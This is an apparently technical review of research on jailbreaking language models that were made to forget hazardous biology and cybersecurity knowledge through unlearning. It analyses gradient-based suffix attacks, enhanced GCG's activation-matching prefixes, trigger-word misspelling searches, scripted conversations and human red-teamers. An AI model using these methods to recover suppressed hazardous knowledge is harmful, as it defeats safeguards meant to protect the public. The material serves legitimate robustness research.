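The first step assumes that the error is small. Dang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between $u$ and the activations on forget-set texts, and found that it clustered near 1 when $c$ was large and sat lower when $c$ was small. So the assumption is reasonable for strongly steered models. But cosine similarity is a forgiving measure. Suppose two tokens have activations $cu + \epsilon_1$ and $cu + \epsilon_2$, with errors of equal length that point in unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity is then

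$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

where $r$ is the length of the error divided by the length of $cu$. A similarity of 0.8 allows $r = 0.5$, which is an error half as long as the target itself.

The gap noted earlier is in the fourth step. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a token's one-hot vector $e_i$ is

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{J} = \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h(\mathcal{J} \circ g)(cu + \epsilon)$$

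The size of $\epsilon$ only determines where the second factor is evaluated. The first factor depends on how fast $\epsilon$ changes with the prompt, which can be fast even when $\epsilon$ is small. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

RMU's training does not guarantee anything about this slope. The forget loss penalises the error on real text and contains no derivatives, whereas GCG's gradient measures the effect of blending a token with a trace of another, which never happens in training. The derivation obscures this by treating $\epsilon$ as a random draw from a normal distribution, independent of the prompt. In a trained network, $\epsilon$ is a fixed function of the prompt, and the attacker is interested only in how it changes with the prompt.

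The second factor, the sensitivity of the later layers, may well be small. In both Yi and Zephyr, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a long junk vector shrinks everything else in the activation. Dang and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence. They added a fixed noise vector to the average layer-7 activation on forget-set texts and measured how much the output of later layers changed. They report that RMU minimises the change at layer 8. But they divide the change by the length of the output, and RMU makes activations longer, so this ratio would fall somewhat even if the later layers responded as before.

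They also had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest token score at each step. These scores varied less after RMU. This is consistent with the output depending less on the prompt, though the top score can stay the same when the top token changes.

Even if the gradient becomes tiny, the fifth step does not follow. GCG uses only the order of the gradient's entries, not their size. If every entry shrinks by a factor of a million, the 256 top-ranked swaps at each position stay the same. A uniformly small gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds it to zero, which in one common 16-bit number format happens below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Otherwise, the smaller gradient hurts GCG only if unlearning shrinks the useful entries more than the useless ones, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

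Measuring the gradients would answer most of these questions. A researcher could compute the token gradients for the same prompts on the original and unlearned models, compare their sizes, and check how well the ranking predicts the true change in loss. The paper's main text contains no such measurement. Dang and colleagues instead cite Li and colleagues' experiment, which they say implicitly verifies their analysis. But the theory was meant to explain that experiment, and GCG would have failed in the same way if its target or the position of its suffix had been wrong.

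### A gate that looks flat from inside

A different argument for masked gradients does not need $\epsilon$ to be small. It starts from the step-like behaviour described earlier, in which RMU adds noise once it recognises a hazardous topic. Suppose that a single number $s$ measures how hazardous the prompt looks to the model, and that the strength of the noise is

$$n(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10s}}$$

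This is a steep sigmoid, close to 1 when $s$ is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below.

| Hazard score $s$ | Noise strength | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.066 |

An openly hazardous question might start at $s = 1$, where the slope is more than 5,000 times smaller than at the threshold. Suppose one token swap would lower $s$ to −0.5, turning the noise almost entirely off. The swap would reduce the noise by 0.993, but GCG, which extrapolates from the slope at $s = 1$, estimates a reduction of about 0.0007.

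This would not matter if the loss depended only on the gate. The swap would still rank first, because the estimates for all other swaps would be even smaller. GCG would shortlist it, run the model on it and measure the large drop in loss.

The attack can fail when other things affect the loss too. A noisy model still gives some tokens higher probability than others, and some swaps might slightly raise the probability of the target's first word without affecting the noise. Suppose 300 swaps at each position have an estimated gain of 0.01. They fill all 256 places on the shortlist, so the attack never tests the swap that would open the gate, which is gradient masking in the full sense.

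Random search would do better here. If ten of the 640,000 possible swaps opened the gate, a search that tried 512 random swaps a round would find one every 125 rounds on average. GCG would miss all ten as long as the decoys filled its shortlist.

Random search loses this advantage if no single swap is enough. Suppose each useful swap lowers $s$ by only 0.3, so the attacker needs five. The noise strength then goes from 0.99995 to 0.9991, 0.982, 0.73, 0.12 and 0.007. The first swap gains less than 0.001, so any decoy that gains 0.01 beats it, even when the attacker compares true losses. Both searches can stall on the same plateau, so a failed random search would not rule out a working prompt that RMU makes hard to find.

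A real model has thousands of activations and no single hazard score, so this example shows only that the gradient can be flat even when a working prompt is nearby. Whether RMU behaves this way depends on how sharply its noise switches on.

### Where the noise starts

Łucki and colleagues measured the onset in Zephyr-7B. They gave the RMU model a WMDP question about what might happen if a virulence factor passed from one microbe to another, and computed the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of tokens. At layer 7, the activations of tokens up to position 22 were quite different from those of later tokens. From position 23 on, tokens had similarities above 0.8 with each other, except for a few chat-format tokens at the end. Token 23 is "vir", the first piece of "virulence". The original model's activations had no such break.

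The noise thus appears within a single token and persists through the rest of the prompt, which fits the steep gate well. But this does not show that the gradient is flat, because the comparison is between tokens within one prompt, and an attacker needs to know how the activations change between prompts.

By layers 20 and 31, the tokens were no longer nearly identical. Their average similarity had fallen to about 0.3, and Łucki and colleagues describe the representations as somewhat similar but distinct. If every token after "vir" carried only the same vector, the later layers would have had little to tell them apart with. Some distinguishing information must get through, whether from the error term, the tokens' positions, or attention to the clean tokens before "vir". This makes it hard to maintain the simplest version of the vanishing-gradient argument, in which the output barely depends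 on the prompt.

The switch is also less abrupt during conversation. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sound advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", wrote meaningless sentences, and ended in fragments. Questions about viruses or pathogens also degraded the output. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly dangerous word leads the model to write more dangerous words, each adding more noise. Prompts like these may be near the threshold, where the slope is large and GCG's gradient is most informative. Li and colleagues' questions, which openly asked for help with a virus and an exploit, were probably far past the threshold, on the plateau.

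### Why a suffix comes too late

In Yi-34B as in Zephyr-7B, the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ depends only on that token and the ones before it:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > t$$

No suffix can therefore change the activation of any token in the question about virulence, including "vir", where the noise starts. The derivative is exactly zero, as it would be in the original model. That zero is correct, since the suffix has no influence there, so this is not gradient masking.

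The same is probably true of Li and colleagues' prompts, although nobody has published a token-by-token measurement of the noise in Yi-34B. In their cybersecurity question, "exploit" is the fifth word, so if it triggered the noise, nearly the whole question was distorted before the suffix began.

Placing the suffix at the end of the prompt did not weaken the attack against the original model. A model starts its refusal after it has processed the whole prompt, so text at the end can still make it more likely to comply.

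A suffix can still influence an RMU model by changing its own activations and those of the reply. In Zephyr-7B, RMU altered only layers 5 to 7, so a suffix token could gather information about the question in earlier layers, before noise is added. That token and every token of the reply would then have to avoid picking up noise. This seems difficult, because the gate responds to hazardous content and the suffix token would be carrying it, but it is not provably impossible. A suffix might also partly cancel the noise.

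The target reply, "To make influenza A more virulent", made the task even harder because it contains the kind of words that trigger the noise. Even an attacker who kept such words out of the prompt would need the noise to stay off while the model wrote them in its reply, or the rest of the answer would become incoherent.

Text placed in front of the question does not have this limitation, because it can change the context in which the model reads "virulence" and so perhaps stop the model from reacting to the word. Łucki and colleagues therefore moved their adversarial tokens to the front when they redesigned the attack.

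### Four explanations for the failed attack

The result on Yi-34B has at least four possible explanations, each of which suggests a different next experiment.

| Explanation | What would be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradients | A working suffix exists, but the gradient keeps GCG from finding it | Draw candidate swaps from the whole vocabulary and see whether the attack improves |
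| Wrong target | GCG can lower its loss, but a low loss does not bring out the answer | Keep the search and replace the target with one that requires working knowledge |
| Wrong position | Working prompts exist, but not with the added text at the end | Move the adversarial tokens in front of the question |
| Real robustness | No prompt brings the knowledge out | Make all these changes together, on many questions, and keep failing |

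Masked gradients have the least direct evidence. The derivation does not establish that gradients are masked, and the gate example shows only that they could be. Measuring the token gradients, or running the same attack with a random shortlist, would provide much better evidence than either.

The evidence that GCG was optimizing for the wrong target is stronger. The reply that began "To make influenza A" and then collapsed is what one would expect if GCG had reached its target but the target was wrong. Łucki and colleagues found the same problem without running a search. When they gave an RMU model the start of a correct answer, it still descended into gibberish. They caution that standard GCG can make noise-based unlearning look more effective than it is.

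The argument about the suffix's position follows from the architecture and does not depend on how well GCG searches. Since the noise was measured to start at "vir", the argument implies that the attack could not change the activations where the noise began. The main uncertainty is whether the noise starts in the same way in Yi-34B, which uses a different layer and a much larger $c$.

These explanations can all hold at once, so testing them one at a time is risky. If the target and the position are both wrong, fixing only one may still produce gibberish, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Better gradients would not help an attacker who uses them to optimise a suffix that cannot work.

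RMU may really be robust, and Li and colleagues' result is what we would expect if it were. But GCG would probably have failed on these two questions even if a working prompt existed, because it was searching for an opening phrase in a place where it could not prevent the noise. The result is therefore very weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

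## The redesigned prompt attack on RMU

Łucki and colleagues found text that undoes much of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B. Putting this text before each question raised the model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. So this model still had the knowledge, and a prompt could bring most of it out. It is harder to tell why this attack worked when the first one failed, because they changed almost everything about the attack at once. Later studies that ran it on RMU models got much weaker results.

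### Forcing the start of an answer

GCG usually tries to make a model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. Before redesigning the attack, Łucki and colleagues tested whether such an opening would help against RMU. In the prefilling test mentioned earlier, they supplied the start of a correct answer, and the RMU model continued with gibberish. Openings of various lengths didn't help, so they concluded that a straightforward use of GCG is "doomed to fail" against RMU.

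Prefilling uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this result. The result suggests that even a perfect optimiser could reach GCG's target without eliciting useful output.

The test was informal, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions. It shows only that prefilling the target phrase isn't enough by itself to get the model to answer. A suffix might make the phrase likely by suppressing the noise, and the model could then produce the rest of the answer too.

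### How enhanced GCG works

Łucki and colleagues based their attack, enhanced GCG, on FLRT, which Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar had published a few months earlier. FLRT fine-tunes a copy of the target model to comply with harmful requests, then searches for a prompt that makes the target model's internal activations similar to the copy's. To undo unlearning, an attacker can use the original model in place of the fine-tuned copy.

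The attack on RMU runs as follows.

1. Have the original Zephyr-7B answer a hazardous question, and keep the first 35 tokens of its answer.
2. Put a prefix of at least 100 tokens in front of the question.
3. Run the original and unlearned models on the same text, consisting of the prefix, the question and the answer. Measure how far apart their activations are at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that RMU altered.
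4. Edit the prefix to reduce this distance, and repeat.
5. Once a prefix works on an easy prompt, use it as the starting point for a harder one.

Up to a constant factor, the distance is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \sum_{l \in \{5,6,7\}} m_l \sum_i w_i\, \lVert h_l(t_i) - h_{0,l}(t_i) \rVert^2$$

where $h_l(t_i)$ is the activation of token $t_i$ at layer $l$ in the RMU model and $h_{0,l}(t_i)$ is the same activation in the original. The multipliers $m_l$ give the three layers equal influence. The weights $w_i$ fall steadily from 2 for the earliest token to 1 for the last, because noise that starts early spoils everything after it. The sum includes the tokens of the question, where the noise often begins.

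RMU's retain term uses this same squared distance to preserve the model's normal behavior on harmless text. RMU reduces this distance by changing the weights, whereas the attacker changes the prompt to reduce it on hazardous text.

In FLRT, the comparison model reads the question without the prefix, so its activations stay fixed throughout the search. Łucki and colleagues let both models read the prefix and report that this worked much better. They warn that the activations may then drift from their original values. For example, a prefix that confused both models in the same way would also have a low loss.

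FLRT also rewards prompts that make a target phrase more likely. Łucki and colleagues say they dropped FLRT's preference for fluent prompts, but don't say they dropped this reward, so enhanced GCG probably still includes it.

The search requires the original model or a close substitute. Łucki and colleagues suggest making a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model until its protection is gone. An outsider could not obtain the original model or fine-tune the unlearned one if the company kept the weights of both private.

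### How much the prefixes recovered

Łucki and colleagues optimised the attack on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They then tested the resulting prefixes on the whole benchmark.

They also attacked two versions of Zephyr-7B that they had trained by other methods. One was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of correct answers to hazardous questions. The other was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary safety training method, used here to teach the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

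| Questions | Method | Before attack | Under enhanced GCG | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (original model 64.4%) | RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| | NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| | DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |
| Cybersecurity (original model 42.6%) | RMU | 27.7% | 35.3% | 51% |
| | NPO | 32.7% | 37.0% | 43% |
| | DPO | 33.5% | 36.7% | 35% |

The biology gain for RMU is too large to be explained by how it was scored. The six training questions make up less than half a percent of the 1,273 questions. Łucki and colleagues analysed 24 prefixes for RMU, and picking the best of 24 equally good prefixes would add only about three points by chance. The cybersecurity gain of 7.6 points is also well beyond chance, but the recovered shares are much noisier for cybersecurity, so the ranking of the three methods means little.

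The prefixes' effectiveness depended on the prompt format. With one prefix, the unlearned model scored 51.4% when the questions were wrapped in Zephyr's chat format and 31.2% when they were not, barely above its score without any attack.

Higher-scoring prefixes did not always produce readable answers. For each of the 24 prefixes, Łucki and colleagues had the RMU model write 50 tokens after each question and measured how improbable the text was under the original model. In the chat format, among prefixes that scored below 40%, those with higher scores tended to produce more natural text. Above 40%, this pattern did not hold, and the highest-scoring prefixes did not produce the most natural text. With some prefixes, the model conversed fluently again but gave confident wrong answers.

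This result is hard to compare with that of the first attack because Li and colleagues judged written answers to two open questions, while Łucki and colleagues counted correct letters on a multiple-choice test. A prefix that makes the model favour the right letter has brought out knowledge, but the model may still produce nonsense when asked for written instructions.

### Why the attack also works on NPO and DPO

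Enhanced GCG also recovered about half of what NPO and DPO had suppressed, although neither method pushes activations towards a random vector. The attack evidently does more than get around noise, so its success against RMU doesn't show that noise had hidden the gradient from standard GCG.

Łucki and colleagues report only the enhanced attack on the NPO and DPO models, not standard GCG. If standard GCG worked on those models and failed on RMU, that would suggest that something particular to RMU had blocked it. If it failed on all three, noise would be a poor explanation for the failure.

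RMU lost a larger share of its biology protection than the other two defences, which is surprising if its noise makes gradients useless. But the attack on RMU was adapted to it, with extra weight on early tokens and a loss that covered the question, so the ranking may reflect the attacker's effort more than the strength of the defences.

The DPO result is also a check on the attack. DPO trains a model to refuse, and there is little reason to think it erases much knowledge. If most of the knowledge was still there, enhanced GCG recovered only 58% of it. The 30% that it failed to recover from RMU could therefore also still be in the model.

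*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) confirms that enhanced GCG works on NPO. It attributes this weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, where the unlearned model's probabilities under attack remain close to the original's. It also reports that the attack has no effect on versions of NPO trained to withstand small changes to their weights. As with the first RMU result, this failure could mean that the training removed the working prompts or only made them harder to find.

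Methods with and without noise may also differ less than they seem to. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that preference methods such as NPO disturb internal representations in a noise-like way. They found that layer 8 became less sensitive to added noise after either kind of unlearning. However, their derivation assumes that the disturbance is small, and this assumption is doubtful for RMU.

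### Which change made the difference

Enhanced GCG differs from the first attack in at least four ways, and each supports a different explanation of why the first attack failed.

| Change in the attack | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The loss compares activations as well as rewarding a phrase | The first attack had the wrong target |
| The added text comes before the question | The first attack put its text in the wrong place |
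| The activation loss stops at layer 7, so its gradient avoids the later layers | Noise had masked the gradient |
| The added text has at least 100 tokens instead of 20, and the search starts from prefixes that worked on easier prompts | The first search was too weak |

Łucki and colleagues report no experiment that tests these changes one at a time. They say only that letting both models read the prefix worked better, and they give no numbers. They also attacked Zephyr-7B, whereas Li and colleagues' failed attack was on Yi-34B.

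There was already separate evidence that the first attack used the wrong target and the wrong position. Together, these two errors would explain its failure even if the gradients had been perfect.

There is no comparable evidence that the gradients were masked, though the new attack would also have helped if they were. Its activation loss should weaken the decoy swaps that made GCG fail in the earlier steep-gate example. Noise probably accounts for most of the distance between the two models at layer 7, so a swap that reduces the noise would rank near the top even where the slope is tiny. Starting from an easier prompt could also help if that prompt is closer to the threshold, where the slope is larger.

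The attack's success also does not prove that the gradients were informative, because FLRT borrows some of its steps from BEAST, an attack that builds prompts by sampling likely next tokens and uses no gradients. Łucki and colleagues do not say how much of the improvement came from those steps.

An ordinary suffix attack has since failed on another RMU model. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tried one on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, after RMU had cut its biology score from 58.6% to 31.5%. The attack got text about *E. coli* and viral RNA out of the original model but only gibberish out of the RMU model. One would expect this if the attack's target and position were wrong, but it may also have failed because the search was short. The test used a single question and tried 6,400 prompts (200 rounds of 32 candidates), compared with 256,000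 in a standard GCG run.

A proper comparison would need eight attacks on the same model and questions, one for each combination of two losses, two positions for the added text, and gradient-based or random shortlists. If random shortlists did as well as gradient-based ones with the old target-phrase loss but not with the other loss, that would be good evidence that the old loss had a masked gradient.

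### Weaker results on other RMU models

Dang, Hoang and colleagues ran enhanced GCG on their own RMU version of Zephyr-7B and recovered almost none of the lost biology accuracy. When they built the attack from biology texts, the biology score rose from 28.0% to 30.9%, recovering 8% of what unlearning had removed. When they built it from cybersecurity texts, the biology score was 27.4%, slightly lower than with no attack.

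They also tested Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues had introduced in their 2024 paper. It is meant to work in the later layers, where ordinary RMU's fixed target distance is too short. Adaptive RMU instead sets the distance for each text in proportion to the length of its activations in the original model:

$$\text{target} = \beta\, \lVert h_0(x_f) \rVert\, u$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed factor, which was 5 in the 2024 study and 3 in the later one. Adaptive RMU cut biology accuracy by about 16 points more than RMU did, averaged over layers 11 to 31.

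The later study was mainly about a different problem, which is that RMU models can break down on harmless questions that contain a word from the forgotten topic. When the researchers replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the RMU model's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%. They compare such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model.

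Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a little random noise to the original model's activations on retain texts during training. The unlearned model learns to match these slightly noisy targets, which should make it less sensitive to single words. With RNA, the model scored 52.3% on the altered MMLU questions. RNA adds no noise when the finished model runs, so unlike some of the image defences, it does not give an attacker random gradients. It was not designed to stop people from recovering unlearned knowledge.

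The table gives the results of the attack built from biology texts. The original model scored 64.5%. To keep the model close to the original on retain texts, the KL version of NPO compares the probabilities of the outputs, and the MSE version takes the squared difference between the logarithms of those probabilities.

| Method | Before attack | Under enhanced GCG | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
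| RMU | 28.0% | 30.9% | 8% |
| RMU with RNA | 30.5% | 42.8% | 36% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4% | 43.9% | 41% |
| Adaptive RMU with RNA | 31.3% | 34.6% | 10% |
| NPO, KL version | 28.8% | 32.2% | 10% |
| NPO, KL version with RNA | 29.6% | 49.7% | 58% |
| NPO, MSE version | 27.0% | 52.9% | 69% |
| NPO, MSE version with RNA | 30.6% | 32.4% | 5% |

Plain RMU resisted the attack, but this study found prompts that worked against noise-based unlearning. The attack built from cybersecurity texts raised Adaptive RMU's biology score from 29.4% to 41.3%. A prefix optimised on cybersecurity texts is very unlikely to have contained the answers to biology questions, so it probably interfered with a mechanism that suppresses both subjects.

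*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* provides a third result, using enhanced GCG alongside other attacks and reporting the highest score that any of them reached. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, the biology score rose from 31.7% to 36.4%, so enhanced GCG recovered at most 14%. For NPO, the best attack raised the score from 25.3% to 51.7%, a recovered share of 65%. RMU was the most robust of the methods tested, whereas Łucki and colleagues had recovered more from RMU than from NPO. The score of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B rose even less, from 25.0% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score had fallen from 60.1% to 40.2%, so some of that robustness may simply be damage to the model.

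### Why the results differ

Different amounts of remaining knowledge cannot explain RMU's low score under enhanced GCG in Dang, Hoang and colleagues' study, because other methods recovered knowledge from the same model that enhanced GCG did not. Removing certain directions from the activations raised the biology score to 64.0%, and deleting selected weights raised it to 57.7%.

The two RMU models were similar but not identical. Łucki and colleagues attacked a copy published by RMU's designers, while Dang, Hoang and colleagues trained their own with the same layer, target distance and retain weight. The different random direction and training run could have made one model harder to attack through prompts than the other, but nobody has shown that RMU models trained with the same settings vary this much.

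The attacks may also have differed. The later study describes enhanced GCG as a search, with 1,500 update steps, for a prefix that makes a target continuation more likely, and does not mention matching activations. As described, the goal is close to the one that prefilling had shown to be inadequate. But the description may be incomplete, and the same attack recovered 41% from Adaptive RMU, which also relies on noise.

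Prompt format is another possibility. One prefix from Łucki and colleagues lost 20 points when they removed the chat format, so a search run in one format and scored in another could easily appear to fail.

The most likely explanation is that the search is unreliable. In the table, adding RNA helped the attacker against RMU but hurt the attacker against Adaptive RMU. It also had opposite effects on the two versions of NPO, raising the score under attack by 17.5 points in one and lowering it by 20.5 in the other. A small change in training seems unlikely to have such contradictory effects on whether working prompts exist.

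Attacks that edit the model directly gave much more consistent results. Across the same eight models, removing directions from the activations gave biology scores between 58.8% and 64.8%, while enhanced GCG gave scores between 30.9% and 52.9%. The models held similar amounts of recoverable knowledge, but enhanced GCG recovered very different fractions of it.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and attack, so we don't know how much the scores vary between repeated searches. Running the search many times from different starting prefixes would show whether 30.9% was bad luck. If RMU still resisted, the next step would be for each team to attack the other's model, starting with the prefixes that had already worked on the published copy.

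## Attacks that use no gradients, and attacks transferred between models

Unreliable gradients cannot affect a search that computes none. If such a search finds working prompts that GCG misses, while editing the same part of the prompt and aiming at the same goal, then GCG's gradients are the problem. Gradient-free attacks are therefore the most direct test of Dang and colleagues' argument that RMU gives attackers unreliable gradients. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applies the same explanation to enhanced GCG, a redesigned version of GCG.

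An automatic search that alters the spelling of hazardous questions and a team of human testers have both extracted a good deal of information from RMU models without using gradients. Both disguised the hazardous words, which a GCG suffix cannot do. Their success is good evidence that working prompts exist, but it doesn't settle whether GCG missed those prompts because of the gradient. Simpler tricks, such as translating the question, recovered almost nothing on WMDP.

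### Altering the words that trigger the noise

RMU changes only a language model's early layers, which deal mostly with the surface of the text, so Łucki and colleagues suspected that it reacts to keywords. They first altered the WMDP biology questions in 13 ways that ignored their content, inserting stray characters at fixed intervals of 1 to 15 characters. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B seemed more willing to discuss hazardous topics, but its score barely changed.

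They then chose the places to alter by looking inside the model:

1. Compute an "unlearning direction" at layer 7, which is the difference between the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions.
2. Run the RMU model on a question and measure how closely each token's activation aligns with that direction, using cosine similarity.
3. Alter the first token whose similarity exceeds a threshold, by splitting it with a space or putting a symbol in front of it.
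4. Repeat until no token exceeds the threshold or the search reaches its limit.

The attacker needs the weights to read the activations, but the search computes no derivatives and does not use the model's answer. It produces plain text that anyone could paste into a chat window.

The search works from left to right. Later text cannot affect earlier tokens, so a token that has dropped below the threshold stays there. The search also works against a steep gate, because it makes random changes to a flagged token until the token's similarity falls, which doesn't require a gradient.

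With a threshold of 0.5, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr-7B on the same altered questions. The model had responded to the unaltered example question about virulence factors with gibberish, but it answered the altered version correctly and continued coherently.

A gap of 2.2 points doesn't by itself show how close the RMU model came to the original 64.4%, because the original model may also do worse on altered text. If the original model fell to 50%, for example, the RMU model would score 47.8%, a recovered share of 52%. Alterations that made the questions unreadable would close the gap completely by reducing both models' scores to 25%. That didn't happen here, since Łucki and colleagues report that the RMU model's score greatly improved.

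They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They had the original model write 50 tokens after each question, then measured the RMU model's perplexity on that text. With the unaltered questions, it was 2,373, about 1,600 times the original model's. With altered questions, it fell to 22 at a threshold of 0.4, but only to 73 at 0.2 and 213 at 0.8, probably because a low threshold garbles too much of the question and a high one leaves too much noise. Even at the best setting, the RMU model's perplexity was about 16 times the original's, so the alterations did not fully restore its normal behaviour.

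The alterations may also give away some answers. In the published example, the correct option had the most hazardous wording and so received the most alterations. A model might choose it just because it was the most altered. The NPO and DPO models also scored higher on the altered questions, although the search had used only the RMU model. All three models may react to the same words, or the altered text may contain hints. Testing the questions on a model that never learned any biology would help distinguish these explanations.

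The two experiments by Łucki and colleagues show that a gradient-free attack can fail even when very similar prompts would work. Their first set of alterations hardly raised the score. Inserting characters at regular intervals either misses some of the trigger words or damages the rest of the prompt. If they had stopped after that first set, they might have concluded that misspelling does not work against RMU.

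The successful search is weaker evidence about GCG's gradients because it differs from the failed GCG attack in the model, the goal and the part of the prompt it edits. A cleaner test would let GCG edit the words of the question, use the same similarity measure as its loss, and compare gradient-based shortlists with random ones.

### Rephrasing, translation and scripted conversations

Łucki and colleagues also tried paraphrasing questions to avoid keywords, translating them into less common languages, adding harmful examples and changing the chat format. None of these helped much. They considered hiding the question in a puzzle the model would have to solve first, but Zephyr-7B was not good enough at the puzzle. A more capable model might be more vulnerable to this attack.

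Doshi and Stickland (2024) seem to disagree in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, which tests RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report that simple prompts can raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold, but all the increases that large were for LLMU, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly. The largest increase for RMU on WMDP was 173%, from 6.0% to 16.4% accuracy, which is still below random guessing.

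Scores can fall below 25% because Doshi and Stickland count a missing answer as wrong. They also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Dividing the overall score by this accuracy gives the share of questions answered. The table shows this share before and after the most effective prompt for each RMU model.

| RMU model and subject | Most effective prompt | Score | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
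|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | Translation into Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | Five answered mathematics questions first | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Five answered law questions first | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | Technical terms removed | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% |

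The prompts made the models answer more often, but hardly more accurately. For Zephyr-7B, Doshi and Stickland used the same published copy of the RMU model as Łucki and colleagues, who measured 29.9% on biology with no attack by comparing the model's scores for the four answer letters. Translation into Hindi therefore only returned the model to the score it gets without an attack when every question counts as answered. The two studies describe their findings very differently, but their numbers for RMU on WMDP agree.

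The one real gain came from a Llama-3-8B model that Doshi and Stickland trained with RMU to forget biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. Its score rose from 13.6% to 37.6% when five answered law questions preceded each biology question, compared with 69.6% before unlearning. Answering more often cannot explain a score this far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a simple prompt can recover some knowledge from at least one RMU model. But this model was trained to forget a much broader topic than the others, and Doshi and Stickland found that results varied significantly between checkpoints trained with the same settings, so it may be a poor guide to other RMU models.

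*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* borrowed these prompts for the simple attacks that RMU resisted. It avoided the scoring problem by giving 25% credit for each answer in the wrong format. About 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. With 25% credit for the rest, this gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, close to the overall score of about 30%.

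Even without an attack, the RMU model therefore beats guessing on the questions it answers properly. The paper presents this as support for the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses outputs. Another possibility is that the noise doesn't start on every question, and the model does better on those where it doesn't. If so, some successes in attacks on RMU may come from questions the model would have answered correctly without one.

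The model trained with RepNoise, the other noise-based method, also resisted the prompts. But it scored lower than its base model on a short test of general knowledge, so its robustness may be partly due to a loss of general ability.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* tried two gradient-free attacks, both scripted conversations, on the same RMU copy of Zephyr-7B. The Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) adds fake earlier turns in which the model promises to comply. Crescendo builds up to the question over several turns.

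| Questions | No attack | DIA | Crescendo | Enhanced GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 31.7% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 30.4% | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

If GCG's gradients were useless against RMU, a gradient-free attack might well do better. Only DIA did, on cybersecurity, and its lead of 0.8 points was less than the standard error of about one point. The same attacks could work on other unlearning methods. On biology questions, Crescendo raised the score of an ELM model from 26.6% to 54.1%, while enhanced GCG raised it to 49.3%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is a classic warning sign of gradient masking, but this result concerns ELM rather than RMU.

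This is a weak test of RMU because both scripts are designed to overcome refusals, whereas an RMU model produces noise. Extra conversation about a hazardous topic may start the noise earlier. Worked examples had a similar effect. When answered WMDP questions preceded each biology question, the RMU model's score fell from 31.7% to 24.9%, while the original model's hardly changed.

The researchers also tried PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another. They dropped it because the rewritten prompts contained clues to the answers. Evaluators have to guard against this with any attack that writes a new prompt for each question.

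This study attacked the same published copy of the model as Łucki and colleagues, so its lower score under enhanced GCG must come from a difference in the search, not in the model.

### Human testers

Human attackers did much better than scripts. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack an RMU version of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. The first author, Nathaniel Li, also led the paper that introduced RMU. The testers could hold long conversations and choose from three levels of randomness for the replies, but they could not see the model's weights, activations or probabilities.

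The researchers turned 43 WMDP biology questions into open-ended questions and graded the written answers by hand. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and spent 240 hours on the task in total. The researchers also ran six automated attacks with default settings.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Successes out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | No | 22 (51.2%) |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 5 (11.6%) |
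| GPTFuzzer | No | 5 (11.6%) |
| GCG | Yes | 4 (9.3%) |
| AutoDAN | No | 2 (4.7%) |
| PAIR | No | 1 (2.3%) |
| Zero-shot | No | 1 (2.3%) |
| Any of the six automated attacks | | 11 (25.6%) |

The testers' lead is far too large to be luck. They also obtained written answers, not just higher multiple-choice scores.

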